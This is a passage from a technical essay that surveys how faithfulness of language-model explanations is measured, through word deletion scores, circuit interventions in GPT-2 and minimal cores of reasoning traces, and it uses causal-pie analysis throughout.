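To detect padding, Carton and colleagues removed random words from the human evidence, a few at a time, and measured how quickly each score fell. If sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, they infer that the evidence is redundant, meaning that several words could each have produced the output. If the reverse happens, they infer that the words depend on each other. If both fall slowly, they infer that much of the evidence is irrelevant.

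Causal pies show why the first two inferences are reasonable. Suppose the stated evidence is A, B, C and D, and we drop some of them from it. The table shows whether keeping only the remaining evidence still leads to refusal, and whether deleting it still leads to approval:

| Features dropped | All four form one pie | Each is a pie by itself | The loan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Keeping fails, deleting works | Keeping works, deleting fails | Both work |
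| Two | Keeping fails, deleting works | Keeping works, deleting fails | Keeping works in 2 of 6 cases, deleting in 4 of 6 |
| Three | Keeping fails, deleting works | Keeping works, deleting fails | Both fail |

One large pie matches the pattern for dependence, and four single-slice pies match the pattern for redundancy. The loan rule combines dependence and redundancy, because either pair of features is enough, but only when both features in the pair are present. Dropping one feature changes neither score, so that feature looks irrelevant even though all four belong to a pie. The curves are therefore easier to interpret when the evidence has only one of these structures.

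Carton and colleagues found the pattern for redundancy in their two film-review datasets and in the comments with insults. This is plausible, because a review often praises a film several times. They found the pattern for dependence in the task about contradictions and in a reading test whose questions require combining several sentences.

### Does sufficient evidence help a model learn?

If a few words are enough for a model's output, pointing them out might help a model learn better. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with four small language models and six datasets in which people had marked the evidence words. They trained models to identify these words. Separately, they trained models on the original tasks while directing the models' attention weights towards the evidence.

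Directing attention improved average performance on six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. BERT improved most clearly, by 14%, at recognising arguments about topics not in its training data. But a good sufficiency score didn't reliably predict these gains. For BERT, the correlation was in the expected direction (−0.49), but it was based on only six data points and was not statistically significant. The sufficiency score was also unrelated to how easily models learned to identify the evidence words.

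Kamp and colleagues found that models often did better on individual texts with worse sufficiency scores. On the task where BERT improved most, the version trained with evidence was 62 percentage points more accurate on the worst-scoring tenth of texts than on the best-scoring tenth. For ModernBERT, the difference on its most improved task was only one point. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding text more than the value of the evidence, and rename it "contextual impact".

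Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern. They measured confidence in the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the label the model predicted. Their score can be high only if the full text made the model confident in the correct label, and strongly negative only if the full text left it with little confidence in that label. High scores will therefore tend to accompany correct predictions, whatever the quality of the evidence.

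The weak relationship between sufficiency and learning also doesn't show that sufficiency is a poor test of faithfulness. Evidence can be enough for one trained model to produce its output without helping another model learn the task, because the other model might find the same words unaided or rely on different ones.

Kamp and colleagues also used a hate speech dataset in which several people had marked the evidence. For all four models, the words that at least one person had marked had better sufficiency than the words that everyone had marked. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the disputed words carry useful information. That may be true, but a larger set also tends to score better because it keeps more of the original text.

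### Texts unlike anything in training

Both scores assume that a change in the model's confidence shows how important the removed words were. But a model trained on complete sentences may have had little training on fragments like "sits laying", or on reviews with words missing from every sentence. Its confidence might fall because the text is unfamiliar rather than because an important word is missing. It might also produce the same output for a different reason. Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal devoted a 2021 paper to this problem, and Zhao and Aletras raise the same objection in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023).

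The objection applies more to text than to the loan rule. Every combination of the four loan features describes a possible applicant, and the rule gives a definite answer for each, but most subsets of the words in a review are not something a reviewer would write.

Experiments by Carton and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with shortened text matters for some datasets. They trained one RoBERTa model on full texts and another on only the evidence people had selected, then tested both on that evidence alone. The model trained on evidence was more accurate on four of the six datasets, with a significant gain on the task about contradictions. Both models were tested on the same information, so at least part of the first model's difficulty on that task came from the shortened format.

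However, retraining doesn't give us a better faithfulness score for the original model, because it produces a different model that may use the evidence differently. High accuracy after retraining shows that the evidence contains enough information for the task, but not that it was enough for the model whose output we are explaining. We could train the original model on shortened texts from the start so that they are familiar to it, but this doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

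The same experiments show that a model's confidence can fall without its predictions getting worse. When Carton and colleagues gave the ordinary RoBERTa model only the human evidence, its average sufficiency on the reading test was 0.85, but its accuracy rose. The shortened reading texts left out some distracting material as well as some supporting material. On the task about contradictions, sufficiency was 0.77 and accuracy fell sharply.

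### Deleting part of a word

Zhao and Aletras tried to make deletion less abrupt. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and they set some of these numbers to zero at random instead of removing the whole token. Their version of sufficiency keeps more of the numbers for tokens that the explanation rated as important, and their version of comprehensiveness sets more of those tokens' numbers to zero.

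This "soft" deletion can also distinguish explanations that ordinary deletion treats as identical, such as two that rank "like" and "movie" as the most important words in a review but in opposite orders. Ordinary deletion removes both words in full. Soft deletion uses every word's importance score, so nobody has to choose how many words count as evidence.

To compare the scores, they counted how often each score preferred an explanation from a real method to a random one. They used five explanation methods and four datasets:

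| Score | Preferred the real explanation, ordinary deletion | Preferred the real explanation, soft deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |

The soft scores did better in 16 of 18 averages by explanation method or dataset. The exceptions were soft comprehensiveness on the reading test and soft sufficiency on a set of news articles. But on average, only soft comprehensiveness chose the real explanation more than half the time, and we would expect a coin toss to choose it half the time if there were no ties.

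This test also assumes that explanations from real methods are usually more faithful than random ones. If some of the five methods were themselves unfaithful, a good score would not necessarily rate them above random ones. Soft deletion also doesn't fully answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because a word with half its numbers missing is not a natural input either. Zhao and Aletras argue that the change is milder, and it resembles dropout, a common training technique that hides random parts of a network's data.

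They also found that longer evidence usually got better ordinary scores, but those scores generally became worse at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. A random half of a text often contains enough information to preserve the output. Someone who chose the evidence length with the best score could therefore choose a length at which the score is of little use for judging explanations.

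### What takes the place of deleted evidence

The result also depends on the reference value. Suppose we delete the loan applicant's credit history by leaving the field blank, and the lender's program treats a blank as "no history", which counts as short. If we keep only the missed payment, the program still refuses the loan, because a short history and a missed payment are together enough for refusal. The missed payment therefore gets the ideal sufficiency score of 0, even though it isn't enough by itself.

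Low income and the missed payment had the worst sufficiency score when the reference values were harmless, but they now have the ideal one. Their comprehensiveness score is still ideal, because deleting them leaves neither pair complete. The way the program reads an empty field could therefore lead an evaluator to rate this explanation as perfect on both scores.

For text, we can remove words or replace them with a placeholder that means "missing". Kamp and colleagues tried both on all their models and found similar sufficiency scores, but both methods leave the model with broken text. We could also insert different words, as Watson and colleagues did with "plate", but these may carry a meaning of their own. Even blank text can favour one output, as when a model labels an empty comment "no attack".

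### When the scores rank explanations differently

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a comparison, first published in April 2025, of explanations that list single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases as evidence. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, each pair links part of one sentence to part of the other.

Because phrases contain more words, each form of evidence was limited to the same total number of words. Sufficiency was how often the model's answer stayed the same when only the evidence remained, and comprehensiveness was how often the answer changed when the evidence was removed. Higher is better for both. The comparison covered 12 cases, combining two models, two datasets and three ways of measuring importance. Pairs of phrases had the highest sufficiency in seven cases, and single words had the highest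 comprehensiveness in seven.

A possible reason, in terms of causal pies, is that keeping words that work together helps to complete a pie, while spreading deletions across the text helps to break every pie. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and on one dataset, pairs of phrases were little or no better than randomly chosen words at preserving answers.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that the two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is an example with four yes-or-no features and a model whose output runs from 0 to 20. These are the outputs we need:

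| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

One explanation cites features 2 and 3, and another cites features 3 and 4. Keeping only features 2 and 3 lowers the output by 13, and keeping only features 3 and 4 lowers it by 14, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. But deleting features 2 and 3 lowers the output by 15, and deleting features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so the second does better on comprehensiveness.

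The proof also covers explanation infidelity, a test of whether an explanation's importance numbers predict how the output will change. In this example, features 1 to 4 are deleted one at a time, which lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An explanation that gives these numbers is perfect on this test, but its two highest-ranked features, 1 and 2, do worse on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness than either of the other pairs. This is because feature 1 makes a large difference when the other three are present but contributes little when only feature 2 is present.

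The example doesn't depend on strange behaviour by the model. Adding a feature never lowers the output, and dividing the outputs by 20 would turn them into probabilities.

Suppose the output is yes-or-no and features can only count towards it, as in the loan rule. If sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two explanations in opposite orders, the one with the better sufficiency score must contain a complete pie, and the other must not. Deleting the first explanation's evidence must also leave another complete pie intact, because otherwise that explanation would not have the worse comprehensiveness score. These two pies have no slice in common, so the output is overdetermined. If there is only one complete pie, the two scores can't reverse each other's ranking. Shanklin and colleagues' example shows that graded outputs allow reversals without two such pies.

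### Three choices in a test of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues attribute these disagreements to three choices:

- which changed inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one score

For the sufficiency score, the changed input contains only the stated evidence, and a higher output counts in the explanation's favour. This is a single comparison, so we combine results only if we average over several lengths. The comprehensiveness score compares the original with the text that remains after the evidence is deleted, and a lower output on the remaining text counts in the explanation's favour.

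They rewrote eight published tests in these terms without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some of the tests check whether importance numbers predict changes in the output. Others check whether the output changes when the cited features are disturbed, or whether it stays the same when those features are kept.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they are defined to measure different quantities, not because they measure the same quantity with different errors, so a more careful calculation would not make them agree. They also don't think the tests are based on rival ideas of faithfulness. All eight compare an explanation's claim with the model's outputs, but requiring the claim to be accurate doesn't determine what the claim is. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that we should choose a test according to what the explanation is for, and they apply this to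 the reasons lenders give for refusing credit.

This conclusion fits the tests they studied, which all assess faithfulness to behaviour. They acknowledge that someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal steps would disagree about what faithfulness is. They also leave open whether the choice of reference value is part of the explanation's claim or part of the measurement. If a lender explains why it refused an applicant instead of approving her, a reference applicant who would have been approved is part of the claim. If we replace a word with a blank only because the software requires something there, the blank is part of the measurement.

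Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss causal pies, but pies can help with the choices they describe. They give exact meanings to some of the claims an explanation might make, and they suggest tests that the two ERASER scores leave out. For a rule like the lender's, with harmless reference values, we could test four claims:

| Claim | What to try | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contains a complete pie | Keep only the evidence | Refusal |
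| The evidence cuts through every pie | Delete the evidence | Approval |
| The evidence is exactly one pie | Keep only the evidence, then also drop each member in turn | Refusal at first, then approval every time |
| A list of pies is complete | Delete one member of each listed pie, in every combination | Approval every time |

The test for exactly one pie detects the superfluous feature in A, B and C. Keeping all three leads to refusal, and dropping A or B leads to approval, but dropping C still leads to refusal. The explanation passes three of the four checks, so an average would give it 75%, even though a single failure is enough to show that the evidence is not minimal.

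The last test uses deletion to check for missing causes. If a lender lists only A and B, the applicant is still refused after we delete A, so the list is incomplete. If the lender lists both pairs, we delete one factor from each pair in every combination (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), and each deletion leads to approval. This shows that no pie is missing, because a missing pie couldn't contain either listed pair in full, so at least one of these deletions would have left it intact and the applicant would still have been refused.

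These tests need more model runs than the ERASER scores do. For 20 words of evidence, checking for exactly one pie takes 21 runs, and checking a list of ten separate pairs takes 1,024. For text, each run also has the problems of unfamiliar input and reference values, so a single awkward gap in a sentence could make a language model fail the test.

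## Interventions on a model's internal parts

Deleting words shows how a model's output depends on its input, but two models can respond identically to every deletion and still compute their answers differently. To find out which parts of a model produced an output, researchers change values inside it while it runs.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Every head and block adds its result to a running total that later parts take as input. We can draw the model as a graph, with a connection wherever one part can pass information to another. A circuit is a subset of these parts or connections that researchers say performs a particular task. When a researcher cites a circuit to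 explain an output, the circuit is the stated evidence.

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 heads for this task, including three "name movers" that help write the correct name. Researchers usually measure success by the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

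### Corrupting and restoring

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as three runs of the model. The first uses the original text. The second uses a corrupted text that lacks the key information, for example with "Alice" in place of the second "John". In the third, the researcher repeats one of these runs but gives some of the model's parts the values they had in the other.

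"Noising" corrupts parts of a normal run to test whether the answer depended on them, while "denoising" restores parts of a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to bring the answer back. For the lender's model, we would corrupt a feature by removing it from the applicant with all four problems, and restore it by giving it to an applicant with none.

The choice of reference value matters here too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked out 12 neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values barely differed between questions. The model relied on these neurons, but they didn't explain why it answered "Paris" and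 not "Stockholm", so Mackie would call them part of the causal field.

### Causes that single interventions miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Mueller argues that research on circuits has inherited the weaknesses of the but-for test. Suppose two neurons each push a third neuron close to its maximum. Corrupting only one of them changes little, so a search that tests one part at a time will miss both. Preemption causes a similar problem. GPT-2 small has backup heads that contribute more to the name task when the name movers fail, and a researcher who never disables the name movers may overlook the backup heads.

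Mueller admits that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts have the same effect, their contributions often add up, in which case removing one makes a measurable difference.

The other weakness is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Dependence does pass along a chain if every route from the first step to the last runs through the middle step, and the first step can put the middle one into any of its possible states. A neuron in the middle of a large network will rarely meet these conditions, because so many routes go around it.

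Researchers who keep only the parts that affect the final answer can miss how the model builds up to that answer. An earlier study had found a circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a pattern of activity in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into this pattern. Mueller repeated the search with the layer-3 pattern as the outcome to explain. The new circuit began with detectors for particular numbers, which fed into detectors for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. It also included detectors for numbered citations, which may reflect the test data more than the model's general ability to continue lists. A circuit that included every effect of one part on another would be too large to understand.

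### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse what each intervention can find by treating circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. With two inputs worth 1 each, the gates behave as follows:

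| Gate | Both inputs normal | One normal | Neither normal | Fall when we corrupt one input | Rise when we restore one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting one input at a time finds every input to an AND gate but none to an OR gate. Restoring one input at a time does the reverse. Either method finds every input to an ADDER gate.

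A greedy search does slightly better. It leaves each unneeded input corrupted while it tests the next, so in an OR gate it discards the first input it tests and keeps the second. Which input it keeps depends on the order of testing, just as the pair of loan features we found depended on the order in which we dropped features.

For each gate, the fall minus the rise is 1, −1 or 0. This difference is the contrast *D*₁₁ − *D*₁₀ − *D*₀₁ + *D*₀₀ that epidemiologists use to test whether two exposures share a pie. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effects of corrupting and restoring differ by exactly this kind of interaction term, between the part under test and everything that bypasses it. The term is small when the original and corrupted texts are similar. With less similar texts for the name task, the two interventions ranked the heads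 of GPT-2 medium very differently (a rank correlation of 0.15). Neither ranking is safe to use alone. Corrupting underrates the backup heads, and restoring assigns almost no importance to heads that detect a repeated name, because these matter only when other heads are active too.

Chen and colleagues propose running both searches. They class a connection as AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do. Their proofs assume that each gate feeds directly into the output. The loan rule breaks this assumption because it is an OR of two ANDs. Corrupting any one feature leaves the refusal in place, and restoring any one feature leaves the approval in place, so neither search finds any of the features.

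Greedy searches also fail on it. If we corrupt the features in the order A, B, C, D, we keep C and D. If we start from an applicant with no problems and restore features in the same order, A changes nothing, so we leave it restored. B then completes a pair, so we record it as important and take it out again. C changes nothing, and D completes the other pair, so this search finds B and D. Neither search finds A, and we would classify C as an AND input, B as an OR input and D as an ADDER input, although all four features play equivalent roles.

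### Completing a pie and cutting every pie

In this literature, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is corrupted. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if the model fails once the circuit is removed. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

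Their toy model has four inputs:

- A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, B1.
- A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, B2.
- The output adds B1 and B2, so it is 2 when everything works.

To keep the output at 2, a circuit needs A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. To bring the output down to 0, we have to remove A3, A4 and either A1 or A2.

Chen and colleagues don't mention causal pies, but the first two gates fit the pie model exactly. The AND gate has one pie, {A1, A2}, so both inputs are needed to complete it and blocking either one breaks it. The OR gate has two pies, {A3} and {A4}, so either input completes a pie, and both must be blocked to break every pie.

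The ADDER gate breaks the match, because pies need a yes-or-no outcome and the output now has three levels:

| Outcome | Causal pies | Minimal sets that cut every pie |
|---|---|---|
| Output is 2 | {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4} | {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4} |
| Output is at least 1 | {A1, A2}, {A3} and {A4} | {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4} |

The smallest faithful circuits are the pies in the first row, and the smallest complete circuits are the cutting sets in the second. A faithful circuit preserves the full output, while removing a complete circuit eliminates it, so no single list of pies includes both kinds of circuit.

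*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the hitting-set duality for input features has a counterpart for yes-or-no tests of a circuit. It defines a blocking set as a group of parts such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. A smallest set containing at least one part from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, and the reverse also holds.

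Their result requires that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without this condition, even checking that a circuit is minimal is difficult. For example, a circuit might have one part that computes the answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three ruins the output, so each seems necessary, but removing the cancelling pair together would leave the output intact.

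Hadad and colleagues also used a verifier to search small image classifiers for circuits whose outputs stay close to the full model's under every small change to the image. On traffic signs, only 27.6% of the circuits found by an ordinary search, which checks a sample of images, passed this test. The verified circuits were about the same size, but each took over 16 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search.

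Wang and colleagues used "complete" in another sense. They called a circuit complete if it responds as the full model does when we disable any group of its parts. This requirement is much stronger than the first definition for a rule like the lender's, in which features can only count towards the outcome. The set {A, B, C} is complete on the first definition, because removing all three features leads to approval. It is not complete on the second, because if we disable A, the remaining B and C lead to approval, while the full model still has C and D and refuses.

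Wang and colleagues' definition requires a circuit to contain every slice of every pie. If a circuit lacks some slice of a pie, we can disable everything in the circuit outside that pie. The rest of the circuit can't produce the outcome, but the full model still can with the same parts disabled. This test would have revealed the missing D, which the comprehensiveness score did not detect.

### Three tasks and three search methods

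Chen and colleagues tested their analysis on GPT-2 small with the name task and with tasks about choosing a later year and about grammatical agreement. They used three search methods: ACDC, which is a greedy search, EAP, which estimates each connection's effect while all the others stay intact, and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep. They compared circuits found by corrupting alone with circuits of the same size found by using both interventions, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections.

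Removing the circuits found with both interventions damaged performance more, especially for EAP, which can't detect any OR connection by corrupting alone. Using both also made the searches more consistent. For each setting, they extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. With 1,000 connections per circuit, the average number of disagreements fell by:

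| Task | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| Years | 23.6 | 4.4 | 97.5 |
| Agreement | 19.7 | 5.7 | 108.2 |

These improvements are modest, since two such circuits can disagree on up to 2,000 connections. Faithfulness improved for EAP but hardly changed otherwise. Chen and colleagues describe the contribution of their approach as largely theoretical.

They also found that the share of each gate type depends on the search method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections. We therefore can't infer from these shares how much of GPT-2's computation is redundant. The labelling also relies on the two searches returning equally large circuits. If one returns many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabelled.

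In the circuits that ACDC found for the name task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads back up or substitute for each other. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern need input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that track the preceding word.

### Backups or counterweights?

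Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to eight backup heads that compensate, raising their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect with and without the name movers and ranking heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score averaged 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to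 the loss of the name movers.

They then tested completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, but only for the removal of the name movers. They compared how much this removal changed the circuit's margin and the full model's margin. The two changes differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, and by 0.24 after they added their eight highest-ranked heads. The method works only if the researcher already knows which parts to remove first.

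Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened this signal in steps instead of deleting it, moving it from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls far enough, but most of the parts they studied changed in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of these were "counterweights", which pushed less against the answer, or more in favour of it, as the signal weakened.

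On this account, deleting a signal also removes the opposition to it, so the answer survives better than we would expect even if no backup takes over. Deletion can't distinguish the two accounts because it shows the response at only one strength of the signal. Setting a neuron to zero also weakens the signal by different amounts for different texts. Ahmad and colleagues found the same straight-line pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the circuit for the name task, and all seven were counterweights.

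One of Gong and colleagues' experiments does not show whether the backups were dormant or acting as counterweights. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their normal values, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Counterweights would also produce this drop, because holding one at its normal value keeps its opposition in place. The difference matters for causal pies because a dormant backup belongs to a second pie that the first one cut off, as Suzy's throw cut off Billy's. A counterweight was acting on the output all along, so an explanation of the original answer should include it as an influence against that answer.

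### Many circuits for one task

With only a few parts, we can test every combination. Yavuz did this for two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country. For each question and model, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step ("France"). This made the model prefer "France" to "Paris", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to reverse the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it.

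This result shows overdetermination of the wrong answer, which has two sufficient causes, and not of the right one. By the hitting-set duality, every set of neurons that guarantees the right answer must include at least one neuron from each subset. The neurons' effects were also roughly additive, as Mueller expected, so a points system with a cut-off may describe them better than a list of causal pies.

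Larger circuits for the same task can share few connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits in GPT-2 small that each performed the name task with 100% accuracy when every other connection was set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. Twenty such circuits had only 11 connections in common. The paper concludes that no single circuit is the mechanism for a task, and that these alternatives are active during normal operation, unlike dormant backups.

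Their other results make it harder to treat the two circuits as separate pies. Removing the first circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would achieve. If the circuits were separate, the second would have remained almost intact and the model would still have succeeded. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit. A core of 11 connections shared by several circuits was over 90% accurate on its own, which is some evidence for the first possibility.

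Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced this core to three connections that were 87% accurate by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. The two-out-of-three rule from the first section behaves the same way.

Circuits with different structures can also work the same way. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Some scoring methods can hide these structural differences. If researchers keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, not just those the search selected, measured accuracy can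 rise by as much as 85 percentage points.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task were faithful to other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and blocks recur across examples of a task, but removing them damages performance on unrelated tasks about as much as on the original task. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. A researcher who cites a circuit as the grounds for one output therefore needs to test it on that output, even if it accounts well for the task on average.

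## Minimal evidence in written reasoning

Many language models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they give an answer. Few users ever look at a model's circuits, but they can often read these steps and tend to treat them as the grounds for the answer. The steps therefore serve as the model's stated evidence.

Researchers usually test this evidence by giving the model the question again with only some of its reasoning steps and making it answer immediately. This resembles deleting words from a film review, except that the question is normally left intact. A model that can answer from the question alone will give the same answer whichever steps are missing.

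### Minimal cores

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) look for the smallest set of reasoning steps that preserves a model's answer, which they call the minimal core. They use two standards for whether a set of steps is sufficient. Under the same-answer standard, the model must give the same answer it gave with the full trace, right or wrong. Under the same-distribution standard, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers must also stay close to their original values. If a model is 95% confident in an answer with the full trace and 55% confident in the same answer with half of the trace, that half is sufficient only under the same-answer standard.

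A trace of ten steps has 1,024 subsets, so they search greedily. They try deleting each remaining step, make the least harmful deletion that still meets the standard, and repeat until no single deletion does. For ten steps, this takes at most 55 tests. The result may be larger than the smallest core. It may not even be minimal, because deleting two steps together sometimes meets the standard when deleting either one alone does not. This can't happen with the guarantees for classifiers, where fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, but it can happen here because an extra step can mislead a language model.

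The experiments tested four models, including GPT-5, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The average trace had 9.9 steps, and the search removed 46% of them. With the shortened traces, the models gave their original answers in 86% of cases. This figure is puzzling because the search accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same. Perhaps the models' answers varied from one run to the next.

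The choice of steps mattered. When 40% of the steps were removed, the greedy search preserved 84% of the answers and random deletion preserved 57%. The search removed 34% of the steps from traces for hard questions, compared with 58% for easy questions. Under the same-distribution standard, it removed 34% to 39% of steps overall, depending on how much the probabilities were allowed to change.

Chowdhury and Manocha measure how much less likely the model's original answer becomes when one step is missing, and how concentrated these losses are, rather than counting how many single steps are necessary. The three most important steps account for 65% of the total loss on average. If ten steps mattered equally, any three would account for 30%. But these are shares of a total, so they would be the same if every loss were ten times smaller. Chowdhury and Manocha also point out that steps that can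 replace each other score close to zero, even if the model needs one of them.

A trace can also have more than one core. In one of the paper's examples, two positive numbers have a sum of 10 and a product of 21, and the question asks for the sum of their squares. The trace squares the sum and subtracts twice the product, which gives 100 − 42 = 58. It then works out that the numbers are 3 and 7, and checks that 9 + 49 = 58. The extracted core has three of the six steps, and the example's title describes the check as redundant. But the numbers 3 and 7 also lead to the answer without the first calculation, so the trace contains two complete pies, of which a core needs only one.

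The same example shows a difficulty with the definition. The step that ends in "58" states the answer, so a model that saw only this step would almost certainly answer 58. The smallest core should therefore have one step, or none if the model can solve the problem unaided. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports two checks that address this. It counts the problems for which the model needs its reasoning. There were between 295 and 397 of these in a standard maths test, depending on the model. It also counts the problems for which the reasoning still leads to the correct answer without its "shortcut" steps.

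### How soon the answer is available

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) made models answer after only the first step of a reasoning trace, then after the first two steps, and so on, and recorded when each model first gave the correct answer. They examined 1,880 correct traces from four models on two sets of maths problems. On average, the last 61% to 93% of steps were not needed for a correct answer, depending on the model and the problems. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough in at least half the traces.

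This doesn't show that the answer depended on the first step. The measure starts at one step, so it can't distinguish a first step that was enough from a question that needed no steps. Whether a shortened trace is sufficient also depends on which model reads it. When an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, read the same shortened traces, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. For one of the four models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it fell by almost 60 percentage points.

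Zhai and colleagues trace the excess to training that rewards correct answers and ignores length. In their mathematical model of this training, an extra step never hurts, so no finite average length is optimal. Real traces can go wrong, however. DeepSeek-R1 solved 93% of problems when its responses were moderately short but only 44% when they were among the longest tenth, although harder problems may explain part of that drop.

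### Steps that look decorative

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including film reviews, maths, news topics and medical questions. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence by itself, along with the question, and recorded how often it gave the same answer. Some of the results were:

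| Model | Reviews: deletion changes the answer | Reviews: one sentence is enough | Maths: deletion changes the answer | Maths: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
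| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

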